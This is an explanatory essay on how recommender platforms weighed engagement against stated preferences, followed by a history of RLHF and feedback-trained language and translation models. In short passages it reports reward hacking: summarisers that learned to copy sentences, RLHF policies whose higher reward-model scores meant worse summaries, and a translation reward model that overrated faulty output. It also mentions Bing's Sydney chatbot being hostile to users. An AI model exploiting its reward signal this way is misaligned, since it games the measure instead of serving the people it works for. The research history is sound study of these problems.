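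A longer test would not solve the problem of Goodrow's late nights, because a viewer who stays up every night keeps adding to total watch time. YouTube said it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly from viewer surveys. By 2019 it had also introduced an internal measure called "quality watch time" but, according to Bergen and Shaw, had still not decided how to define it.

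## Did companies also ask people directly, and did the answers match the clicks?

Facebook asked its users for their opinions on a larger scale than YouTube did, and its efforts are better documented. By early 2016 it was surveying tens of thousands of people a day and paying more than a thousand to rate their own feeds. Its main product, News Feed, ranked posts from a user's friends and the pages she followed. Likes, clicks, comments and shares had long been among the main factors.

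The company had reason to be careful with users' opinions. In an account that Facebook (2013) published, a user experience researcher wrote that the team had heard "my feed is cluttered" countless times. She warned that stopping at the literal meaning of such remarks, which here suggested a simpler design, is one of the easiest ways to build a product that doesn't help its users.

### Facebook's paid panel

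In the summer of 2014 Adam Mosseri, who had taken over News Feed late the year before, set up what Facebook called its feed quality panel. According to a Slate report quoted by Carrigan (2016), the company paid several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office every day and comment in detail on what they saw in their feeds. The panel probably started smaller. According to MarTech's *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality*, it began with 30 people in Knoxville and had grown to 600 across the United States by early 2015, each working four hours a day. Time's *How a controversial feature grew into one of the most influential products* also gives the figure of 30, plus about 700 reviewers elsewhere in the country.

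The raters worked in a special version of the site. The Next Web (2015) reported that they used their feeds normally, then answered questions and wrote a paragraph about how they felt about particular stories. A manager on the News Feed team gave an example to explain the purpose. If someone brings him doughnuts, he will almost certainly eat them, but he might still have preferred something else.

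These were deliberate judgments, like the grades that search companies buy, but each rater judged her own feed, so she didn't have to guess what a stranger would enjoy. She saw only what Facebook's ranking had already picked for her, whereas Yahoo's editors had decided which stories could appear.

The News Feed team came to depend on the panel within months. The team began paying a demographically representative sample of Americans to rate their feeds from home, according to the Slate passage in SFist (2016). By January 2016 there were raters in other countries too, according to MarTech's *Facebook’s Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide*. Reporters described the panel mainly as a source of advice that the team in California used to improve the ranking, not as a test that every change had to pass before launch.

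Under Mosseri's predecessor, Will Cathcart, Facebook also began to record how long people read a story after clicking on it, and whether they liked it before or after reading. It found that a like before reading was much weaker evidence of how someone felt about the story than a like after reading.

### From survey answers to ranking

Facebook asked ordinary users shorter questions. One survey showed people two stories that could have been in their feed and asked which they would most want to see. Tas and Chiraphadhanakul (2015), in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*, explain that the company compared each answer with the order its ranking would have used, and treated disagreement as a sign that something needed fixing. In this case, the survey was used to check the ranking, not to train a model.

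From December 2015, Facebook also used the same survey to rank viral posts. A viral hoax gets many comments and reshares, which Facebook's system would normally treat as a sign of interest, but people told the company they didn't want to see hoaxes. If a significant number of respondents preferred other posts to a particular viral post, Facebook could show that post lower in people's feeds. If respondents chose the viral post, its ranking stayed the same.

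Facebook made a larger change two months later. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes a daily survey that asked people to rate each story from one to five stars by how much they had wanted it in their feed. People reported a better experience when they were likely both to rate the top stories highly and to engage with them. News Feed therefore began to combine the probability that a user would want to see a story with the probability that they would like, click, comment on or share it.

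Facebook didn't publish the formula, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose a user has a 12% chance of clicking or liking a hoax and a 3% chance of clicking or liking a friend's long post about her new job. The chance that the user would say they wanted to see the post is 10% for the hoax and 60% for the friend's post. Ranking by engagement alone puts the hoax first. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.012 for the hoax and 0.018 for the friend's post, so the friend's post ranks first.

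Facebook could not survey everyone about every story, so it needed a model to predict the answers. Zhang and Chen don't say that Facebook trained this model on answers people had already given, but it is hard to see how else the company would have got the probability. If it did, survey answers were a training target for one of the two scores, and the predicted answer was an input to the final ranking. The post doesn't name the launch metric.

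Facebook's survey also avoided a weakness of the Netflix ratings, because the company chose whom to ask and which stories to ask about. In another update, Facebook created a ranking signal for posts that a user would find informative. It based the signal on ratings from its surveys and from paid participants, who also explained why they had enjoyed a story. The signal was one of many, according to TechRadar's *Here's how Facebook will make your News Feed more 'informative'*.

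### What YouTube meant by satisfaction

YouTube disclosed much less about its turn to satisfaction in 2016. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company gauged satisfaction with several factors, including viewer surveys, how often people shared videos, and likes and dislikes. Surveys collect deliberate judgments, while shares are behaviour and likes and dislikes are casual ratings. She didn't say whether the surveys were used as a training target, an input or a launch check, and YouTube declined to explain in detail how it used its metrics.

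A paper that YouTube's engineers published the same year suggests the change was still limited. The system it describes was trained on viewing, even though the engineers had survey answers available. YouTube may have started training on the surveys later, or may only have used them to compare versions of the system.

Cost alone doesn't explain why viewing came first. Search engines had long paid people to grade results, and in January 2019 YouTube announced that it was hiring reviewers to train its software under guidelines that Google's search business had used for years.

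### When people say one thing and do another

In Facebook's surveys, many people said they liked news more than frivolous posts, but they clicked almost exclusively on baby photos and funny videos (Fortune, 2017). Netflix had already noticed this kind of conflict and concluded from it that behaviour is the better guide.

Ekstrand and Willemsen challenged that conclusion in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016), presented at the same conference as YouTube's system. They complained that the field had come to favour implicit feedback over ratings, evaluate systems by what users did rather than what they experienced, and ignore stated preferences that conflicted with behaviour.

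They accepted much of the practical case for using behaviour, including that in many applications it leads to recommendations that people respond to more. They cited Amatriain's judgment, from his work at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals are better "almost always", and asked what happens in the remaining cases.

Ekstrand and Willemsen give two possible explanations for a mismatch between what users say and what they do. A user may not understand her own desires, in which case a system that ignores what she says will serve her well. Or she may understand them and be unhappy with what she does, in which case a system that learns from her past behaviour will reinforce a habit she wants to break. Someone who praises documentaries but watches sitcoms could be in either position.

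Neil Hunt, who later co-wrote Netflix's account of its methods, pointed out in a 2014 lecture that how much people watch doesn't show whether they get value from the service or are addicted to it.

They wanted companies to ask users at several points. Users could help decide what a recommender is for, choose between algorithms, or mark friends whose every post they want to read. Companies could also collect people's impressions alongside an A/B test, which measures what users did but often can't show why. One news recommender had already produced more useful suggestions from the feeds a user had explicitly subscribed to than from a wider pool.

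Ekstrand and Willemsen offered an argument and a research programme, but no experiment of their own. They also didn't provide a way to tell which of the two explanations is right for a particular user. Some of their examples, such as eating better or using less energy, are easier cases than entertainment because the user has a definite goal that a system can ask about.

### How impulse can hide a preference

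Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled the case of the unhappy user mathematically. They begin with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who infers she wants more will refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he takes it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

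The model splits a user into a considered self, called system 2, and an impulsive self, called system 1. The user looks at one item after another. While the considered self is interested, an item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth $W$. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability $q$. The impulsive self wants the next item with probability $p$, and whenever it does, the user continues regardless of what the considered self wants.

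A visit therefore has a part that she values and a part in which she has had enough but hasn't yet stopped. The expected net value of the visit, $S$, and its expected length in items, $T$, are

$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The user's considered self knows roughly what visits are worth, so she doesn't open the site if $E[S]$ would be negative, and $S$ and $T$ are then both zero. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$.

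Suppose $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1, so each item she cares about gives her a net gain of 0.5.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.92 | 0 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.71 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
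| Beyond the limit | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Tests of more interesting content and of content that is harder to stop watching will both show visits growing by a quarter, even though the first change makes the user better off and the second halves the value she gets. If the platform can only change how hard the content is to stop, maximising the length of visits will take it exactly to the point where a visit is worth nothing to her. If it goes any further, she quits, and the company will have seen no earlier fall in engagement.

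Content that is hard to stop can also be better content. Suppose that as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, the average value of an item rises from 1.5 towards 1.9. The user is best off at $p = 0.5$, where visits average 11 items and are worth 6 to her. A platform that maximises length would raise $p$ to just under 0.9, where visits average about 18.6 items and are worth nothing to her. So engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit only until $p$ reaches 0.5, and session lengths don't show where that point is.

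The model also shows a weakness in Netflix's argument that dissatisfied members can leave. The user in the table keeps visiting while the value of her visits falls from 5 to almost nothing. In a real population, people would reach their limits at different times, so retention would fall gradually, but the drop would still reflect only the people who had given up. Retention therefore protects users much less from a service that has lost most of its value than from one that is worse than not using it at all.

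Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that aims only to make its users happy, so the problem they describe would remain even without advertising revenue. But they present no data on how common it is. They also assume that users' real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection, which is a philosophical choice. Someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos and feels guilty the next morning might fairly say that the guilt was misplaced.

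### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

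Each participant then judged all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, the survey asked what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, it also asked about ideology and hostility to the other side. The researchers did not assign people to different feeds, so the study compares two selections of tweets for the same person and can't measure the effect of using either one over time.

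The table gives the difference between Twitter's selection and the chronological list, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much answers usually vary from one chronological tweet to another.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | |
| Tweet is partisan | | +0.24 |
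| Tweet is hostile to a political out-group | | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about her own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader feels better about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people wanted the tweets Twitter had picked slightly more than the newest ones, so it is too strong to claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. But the gain was tiny for an elaborate system that had access to each user's history, given that the alternative was no selection. Among political tweets, participants preferred the chronological ones. Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so for politics, the ranking that increases time spent is not the one people said they preferred.

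Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and the significant results survived a correction for the 26 outcomes they tested. They had expected the engagement ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people should return to what makes them feel good. That hypothesis failed, as participants felt more of all four emotions, including anger. The results were qualitatively similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' content instead.

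They then tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each participant's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if she wanted to see such tweets, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, this list was less partisan and less hostile, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

However, while the list contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on her own side than Twitter's selection, it contained about as many attacks on the other side. The two selections also did not differ significantly in how they affected people's feelings about either side. A feed based on what a reader says she wants may therefore be more pleasant for her without being fairer to anyone else.

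When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the list had much less hostile content and didn't increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The rule then served a goal the researchers had added, as well as what the reader asked for.

This part of the study was exploratory and probably makes ranking by stated preferences look better than it is. Participants rated the tweets and their own emotions in one sitting, and someone who has just reported that a tweet made her angry is likely to say she doesn't want more like it. A real platform would also have to predict the answers, whereas the researchers ranked by the answers themselves. On the other hand, the researchers had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's engagement ranking, while a platform could search for civil posts from political opponents. The participants were younger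 and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall.

### Likes, reposts and replies

The divergence also depends on which behaviour a system counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They measured each person's values using a standard set of 19, including tradition, caring and preservation of nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts, and the researchers checked which values the ranking made more prominent.

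Posts from the accounts that people followed matched those people's own values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of values, and −1 the reverse order. The values that X's ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own, with −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

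The researchers then looked at what people did with posts in the 24 hours after installing the study's browser extension.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of these actions, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, a 1% chance of a reply counts for more than a 20% chance of a like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which a user argues with a post she dislikes, and the system counts her reply as interest and shows her more posts to argue with.

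They haven't tested that mechanism causally, and the evidence on behaviour is thin, with 961 actions from 149 people. General values also differ from opinions on a particular post. Someone who cares about tolerance may want to see intolerant posts so that she can answer them. Still, the results weaken the simple contrast between what people say and what they do, because two of the three behaviours agreed with people's stated values.

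### Why surveys stayed a supplement

Facebook also had far more clicks than survey answers, as YouTube's engineers had said of their own site. In 2015 Facebook's users produced billions of likes, comments and clicks a day. If Facebook got 50,000 survey answers in a day with two billion of these actions, it had 40,000 actions for every answer. Epstein told Stanford (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is "easy to measure."

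As with Yahoo's stories, answers also arrive too late to help rank the post they concern. A system can get around this by predicting the answers before anyone has rated the post. But a model trained on few answers learns mostly broad patterns, and if it relies heavily on past clicks, its predictions may add little information beyond the clicks.

A harder problem is that the people who respond may not represent all viewers. Bergen and Shaw reported that loyal viewers, including fans of extreme channels, tend to click "like" and give glowing survey responses. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on recent videos from Red Ice TV, which critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Opponents can also distort the figures. In December 2018, many viewers disliked YouTube's own review of the year to protest against its policies for creators.

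A company can limit the influence of organised campaigns on a survey by choosing respondents at random. This does little to stop fans from skewing the results, because the people who can judge a video are the ones who chose to watch it. The Red Ice figures therefore raise the same difficulty as the Twitter audit. Satisfied viewers are evidence that a video suits its audience, but a company worried about the video's effect on other people has to survey people outside that audience.

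Economists who rely on revealed preference have long doubted surveys, because answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Facebook's finding about news and baby photos fits both that concern and the model of the chips, and a single survey question about what people like can't show which explanation is right. People have less room to flatter themselves when they are asked about a specific post soon after seeing it.

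### Surveys in later ranking systems

From 2019, Facebook asked people "Is this post worth your time?" and used the answers in ranking, according to Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021). A 2020 update to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) describes how the company also combined surveys with actions such as hiding or reporting a post to predict what a person would not want to see. Facebook then made those posts less likely to appear in that person's feed. The survey answers helped train or adjust a prediction, which Facebook used alongside thousands of other signals.

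Facebook is no longer the only company that does this. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms had built models to predict answers to surveys about individual items and had put those models into their ranking algorithms. They also agreed that using such surveys in ranking can improve user retention. These are the shared impressions of people from the industry, which is weaker evidence than published experiments, but they suggest that a company can use survey answers in ranking without losing users.

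Even so, Milli and colleagues judged in 2025 that platforms made minimal use of stated preferences and that engagement was still the dominant factor. Twitter's ranking in April 2023, for example, rested on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli and colleagues attributed the reliance on engagement partly to the scarcity of answers and partly to advertising revenue, which gives platforms a reason to keep people on the site.

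The two aims may conflict less than this suggests. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which moving hostile posts lower in people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared. They call such results far from conclusive, and a platform would need to run the test long enough to see whether people still visit, as well as like posts, as often as before.

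## Why were the first preference-trained language models taught by paid raters?

Facebook and YouTube added survey answers to systems that already learned from clicks and viewing. The best-known early preference-trained language models learned from the choices of people paid to compare pieces of text, not from user behaviour.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which teaches it to write the way people write. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that it also learns to imitate poor writing, and that this training treats a made-up fact as no worse than an odd choice of word. Paid raters supply the missing information by comparing texts and choosing the better one.

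### How the training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, which researchers can repeat.

1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one.
2. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the person picked.
3. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

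The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. For each pair that a person has compared, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the reward model gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the first answer. If she does, the loss is 0.31. If she prefers the other, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

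In the third step, the language model's reward for an answer is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ is the model it started from. If training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely than it was, the answer loses $6.9\beta$ from its score, or 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.1. This penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that people have judged, because the reward model's scores are unreliable elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by weakening the penalty in steps. With light training, people liked the summaries better. With heavier training, they liked them less and less, until a higher score from the reward model meant a worse summary.

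### From backflips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's preferences to train simulated robots and systems that played Atari games. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't write a formula for it, such as scrambling an egg. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one in each pair, taking three to five seconds per answer. About an hour of such comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

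The researchers used a reward model because a system that learns by trial and error needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would have been too expensive. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest.

Applying the method to text took two more years. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried a version with language models in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team there, which finished its first project in 2019.

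*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on the choices of labellers from the company Scale AI, who picked the best of four pieces of text. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

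The researchers also trained a model on a cheaper reward, which came from a program that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on paid comparisons 77% of the time. This is some evidence that judgments made for the task work better for training than opinions collected for another purpose, though labellers from the same company both supplied the training data and judged the results.

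Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers, though paid for deliberate judgments, were checking for copied sentences as a fast way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying.

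Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had been on the 2019 team, therefore worked much more closely with their labellers, whom they recruited through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers. The two groups agreed 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In the 2019 project, researchers and labellers had agreed on 46% of Reddit summaries, but those labellers chose among four options instead of two, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

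The team released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on such comparisons, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate those summaries did so 43% of the time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that later researchers reproduced the work with other models. But the experiment doesn't show that comparisons beat careful examples, because the imitation model learned from summaries hastily written by Reddit users, and the team couldn't afford to buy an equal amount of good ones.

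In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to instructions in general with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), the company hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, trained them, and gave them prompts that customers had sent to an earlier GPT-3 model. Another group of labellers helped evaluate the finished models. Paid raters therefore judged the answers to customers' prompts.

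### Bandit methods for translation

Meanwhile, Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues had been adapting the methods of news sites and advertisers for text. In 2016 they treated translation as a bandit problem, in which the system produces one translation of a sentence, gets a score for that translation only, and adjusts itself in proportion to the score. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the idea to neural networks and noted that the earlier experiments had used simulated feedback.

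Companies were unlikely to let a live translation service adjust itself in this way. Lawrence (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, explained that doing so would slow the service down and that companies want to test an update before customers see it. Companies could train on logs instead, but a commercial service always shows the translation its model scores as most likely. Its log therefore contains no exploration of other translations, which the weighting methods from advertising require.

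In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017), Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler found a way to learn from such logs anyway. Simply raising the probability of each logged translation in proportion to its score can teach the model to copy bad translations along with good ones, a problem Swaminathan and Joachims had described in 2015. Lawrence and colleagues avoided it with Swaminathan and Joachims's remedy, self-normalisation.

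In simulations, their method improved translations by up to 2 BLEU points. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Star ratings and search words on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, then tried these methods on real users. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish, and visitors could point at a title to see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers collected about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

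The customers' ratings were a poor measure of translation quality. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles, their average scores had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). Customers gave one title for a packet of bean seeds a single star, while the experts gave it 4.66. Customers may have been rating the product, the picture or the purchase. But the experts barely agreed with one another either, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Three other annotators, who only had to say whether they agreed with a customer's rating, reached 0.45. The OpenAI teams also found that people struggled to give consistent scores, so they asked for comparisons instead.

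The implicit signal came from searches on eBay, which translated Spanish queries into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. When a customer clicked on a title, the researchers stored it with the query. They kept 164,065 such records and rewarded translated titles for using the customer's own words. For example, one customer searched for "candado", a lock, and clicked on a title that called it a "cerradura". The reward would favour a title that used "candado".

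| What the model learned from | BLEU (higher is better) | Edits needed to match a human translation, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on other kinds of text | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Randomised star ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| All the logged translations from the ratings data, ignoring the stars | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Only logged translations with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
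| All the logged translations from the search data | 34.39 | 47.94 |
| Logged search translations plus the reward for customers' words | 34.52 | 46.91 |

Real star ratings did no better than random ones. One method raised the ratings a reward model predicted customers would give, but only because the model overrated translations with serious faults.

Kreutzer and colleagues' conclusion that implicit feedback works and star ratings don't is correct but incomplete. Nearly all of the six-point gain came from imitating translations that eBay's existing system had produced, regardless of what customers thought of them. Using customers' search queries added 0.13 BLEU points and saved about one edit per 100 words. The share of title words that matched the query rose more, from 63% to 68%, but the training directly rewarded those matches. Clicks were used only to select which titles to keep, not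 as the reward, and the useful information was in what the customer had typed.

The study also casts doubt on the earlier simulations, because a reward model could predict simulated scores with a correlation of 0.88 but real star ratings with a correlation of only 0.12.

### Advertisements and conversations

Clicks were easiest to use for advertising text, because its purpose is to get clicks. According to the survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), Hughes, Chang and Zhang (2019) trained a model to write advertisements with predicted click-through rate as its reward. In their method, self-critical training, the model writes one text by sampling and another by choosing the most likely word at each step. Training makes the sampled text more likely if its predicted click-through rate is higher than the other text's, and less likely if it is lower.

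This resembles the last two steps of RLHF, with a click model in place of the reward model. Other advertising researchers obtained comparisons without raters by pairing texts that had drawn different click-through rates in live tests. *DeepGen* (2022) cites a 2021 study that reported up to 7.01% more clicks from this kind of training.

The signal was harder to find in conversation, since a chat has nothing to click on. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put chatbots online, recorded people talking to them, and computed rewards from the transcripts afterwards. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the cues, which included whether the person laughed, how positive their words were, and how closely their language resembled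 the chatbot's.

The researchers trained the chatbots on stored conversations so that users couldn't teach a live system to say harmful things. A model trained this way can overestimate the reward for replies that the data don't contain, and most replies are missing because there are about 20,000 words to choose from at every step. The new methods did significantly better than earlier ones when 80 people rated the chatbots. Although the system was trained on implicit cues, the researchers still used people's ratings to judge it.

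### Testing the explanations

OpenAI's researchers knew about this work. Ziegler and colleagues cite the eBay study and the 2019 chatbot paper, although the 2017 paper's review of related research covers robots and games and doesn't mention clicks or translation. Ziegler and colleagues also took their penalty for drifting away from the original model from Jaques's work, so one of the main parts of RLHF for text came from researchers who were training models on implicit cues. Stiennon and colleagues trace the reward model to methods for ranking search results, which others had trained on both explicit judgments and clicks.

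By 2020, the two groups were reading each other's work. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites both the 2017 paper on human preferences and the Bing advertising study by Bottou and colleagues.

Another part of the answer is surely that OpenAI had no large user base in 2017, since a company can't log reactions to a summariser without users. But public data on people's reactions to text did exist. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020) used 133 million pairs built from Reddit users' feedback, about 2,000 times the number of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. People liked a chatbot's replies better when the resulting models were used to rank them. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had customers but still paid labellers to judge the answers. Many of those customers were programmers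 building their own applications, so OpenAI probably couldn't see how the eventual readers reacted.

The number of possible outputs also made old logs hard to use. Inverse propensity scoring needs the new model's summary to be in the log, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, there are more than $10^{225}$ possible sequences of 48 pieces, so it almost never would be. The researchers therefore needed a reward model, which can score text that nobody has judged. This doesn't explain why they trained it on raters' judgments, because a reward model can learn from clicks just as well, as it did for advertisements.

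One advantage of raters was that they could judge new text on request, before any customer had to read it. This mattered because a reward model becomes unreliable as the language model learns to write text unlike the text people have judged, so researchers have to collect new judgments during training. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting summaries about two thirds of the time to those of a model trained on a single batch of judgments.

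Clicks are also a poor measure of a summary's quality, because someone who reads a good summary may not need to open the article. A model trained on clicks might therefore learn to leave out the main point. I infer this from headlines on news sites, since none of these papers tested it. Work in other fields supports the inference. Researchers used clicks to train models that write advertisements and search words to train models that translate product titles, and in both cases the users' behaviour was close to what the researchers wanted from the text.

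The usual argument for training on user behaviour was also weaker for language models. YouTube needed a signal for each of millions of videos, which paid raters could never have covered. A language model has already learned a great deal about text before any rater sees its output, so raters only have to teach it, in general, what makes text better. In the 2019 experiments on style, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000. By contrast, Yahoo's test of LinUCB used over 33 million visits to learn which of a few stories people would click on.

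Finally, the researchers wanted considered human approval for its own sake. Stiennon and colleagues aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. They wrote that their work was partly a response to long-term concerns about AI systems that don't do what people want. They gave YouTube's promotion of clickbait as an example of optimising a rough proxy, though the YouTube paper they cited describes a system that had already moved from clicks to watch time.

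Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems safe was to train them on people's evaluations of what they do. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered this impractical because human evaluations cost too much. If his memory is right, paid comparisons were not the obvious choice at the time, and it took people with an unusual motive, making AI safe, to try them at scale.

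I think the poor fit of clicks would have been enough to rule them out for summaries. This reason is weaker for general instructions, because a company can observe whether a user rephrases a question or comes back the next day, so the researchers' interest in human approval probably mattered more there.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano's post defends his work on RLHF against people who share his concerns about AI. They mainly complain that RLHF made language models more useful and profitable, and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. He replies that somebody would have developed it eventually, and that in early 2023 it made little difference to revenue because imitation worked nearly as well. He thinks developing it early let safety researchers start sooner on the problems it doesn't solve.

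In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. He argued that it would have been much harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things by training it to imitate examples instead. He also pointed out that, long after GPT-3 came out, the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded largely by former OpenAI staff.

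Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could use it easily, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The two sides had little evidence to settle this. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained by imitation and one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. Another commenter noted that the two might also have started from different training data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had been hostile to users. He believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might just have done the imitation training badly.

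According to the discussion, OpenAI trained the imitation model on the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Reviewers' judgments therefore shaped both models, and the dispute was over how to use those judgments. Neither side suggested that engagement data, such as clicks, would have replaced them.

I suspect that a product team without the safety research would have started with imitation, which was already the standard way to adapt a language model to a task and had produced nearly all of the improvement on eBay. The team would then have needed people to write or pick the examples, and search companies already knew how to hire and instruct raters. Training on engagement would probably have come later, because a chatbot has to be good enough to attract users before it can learn from them. Starting with imitation would have delayed training on paid comparisons, perhaps by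 a few years, but I doubt that clicks would have replaced them.

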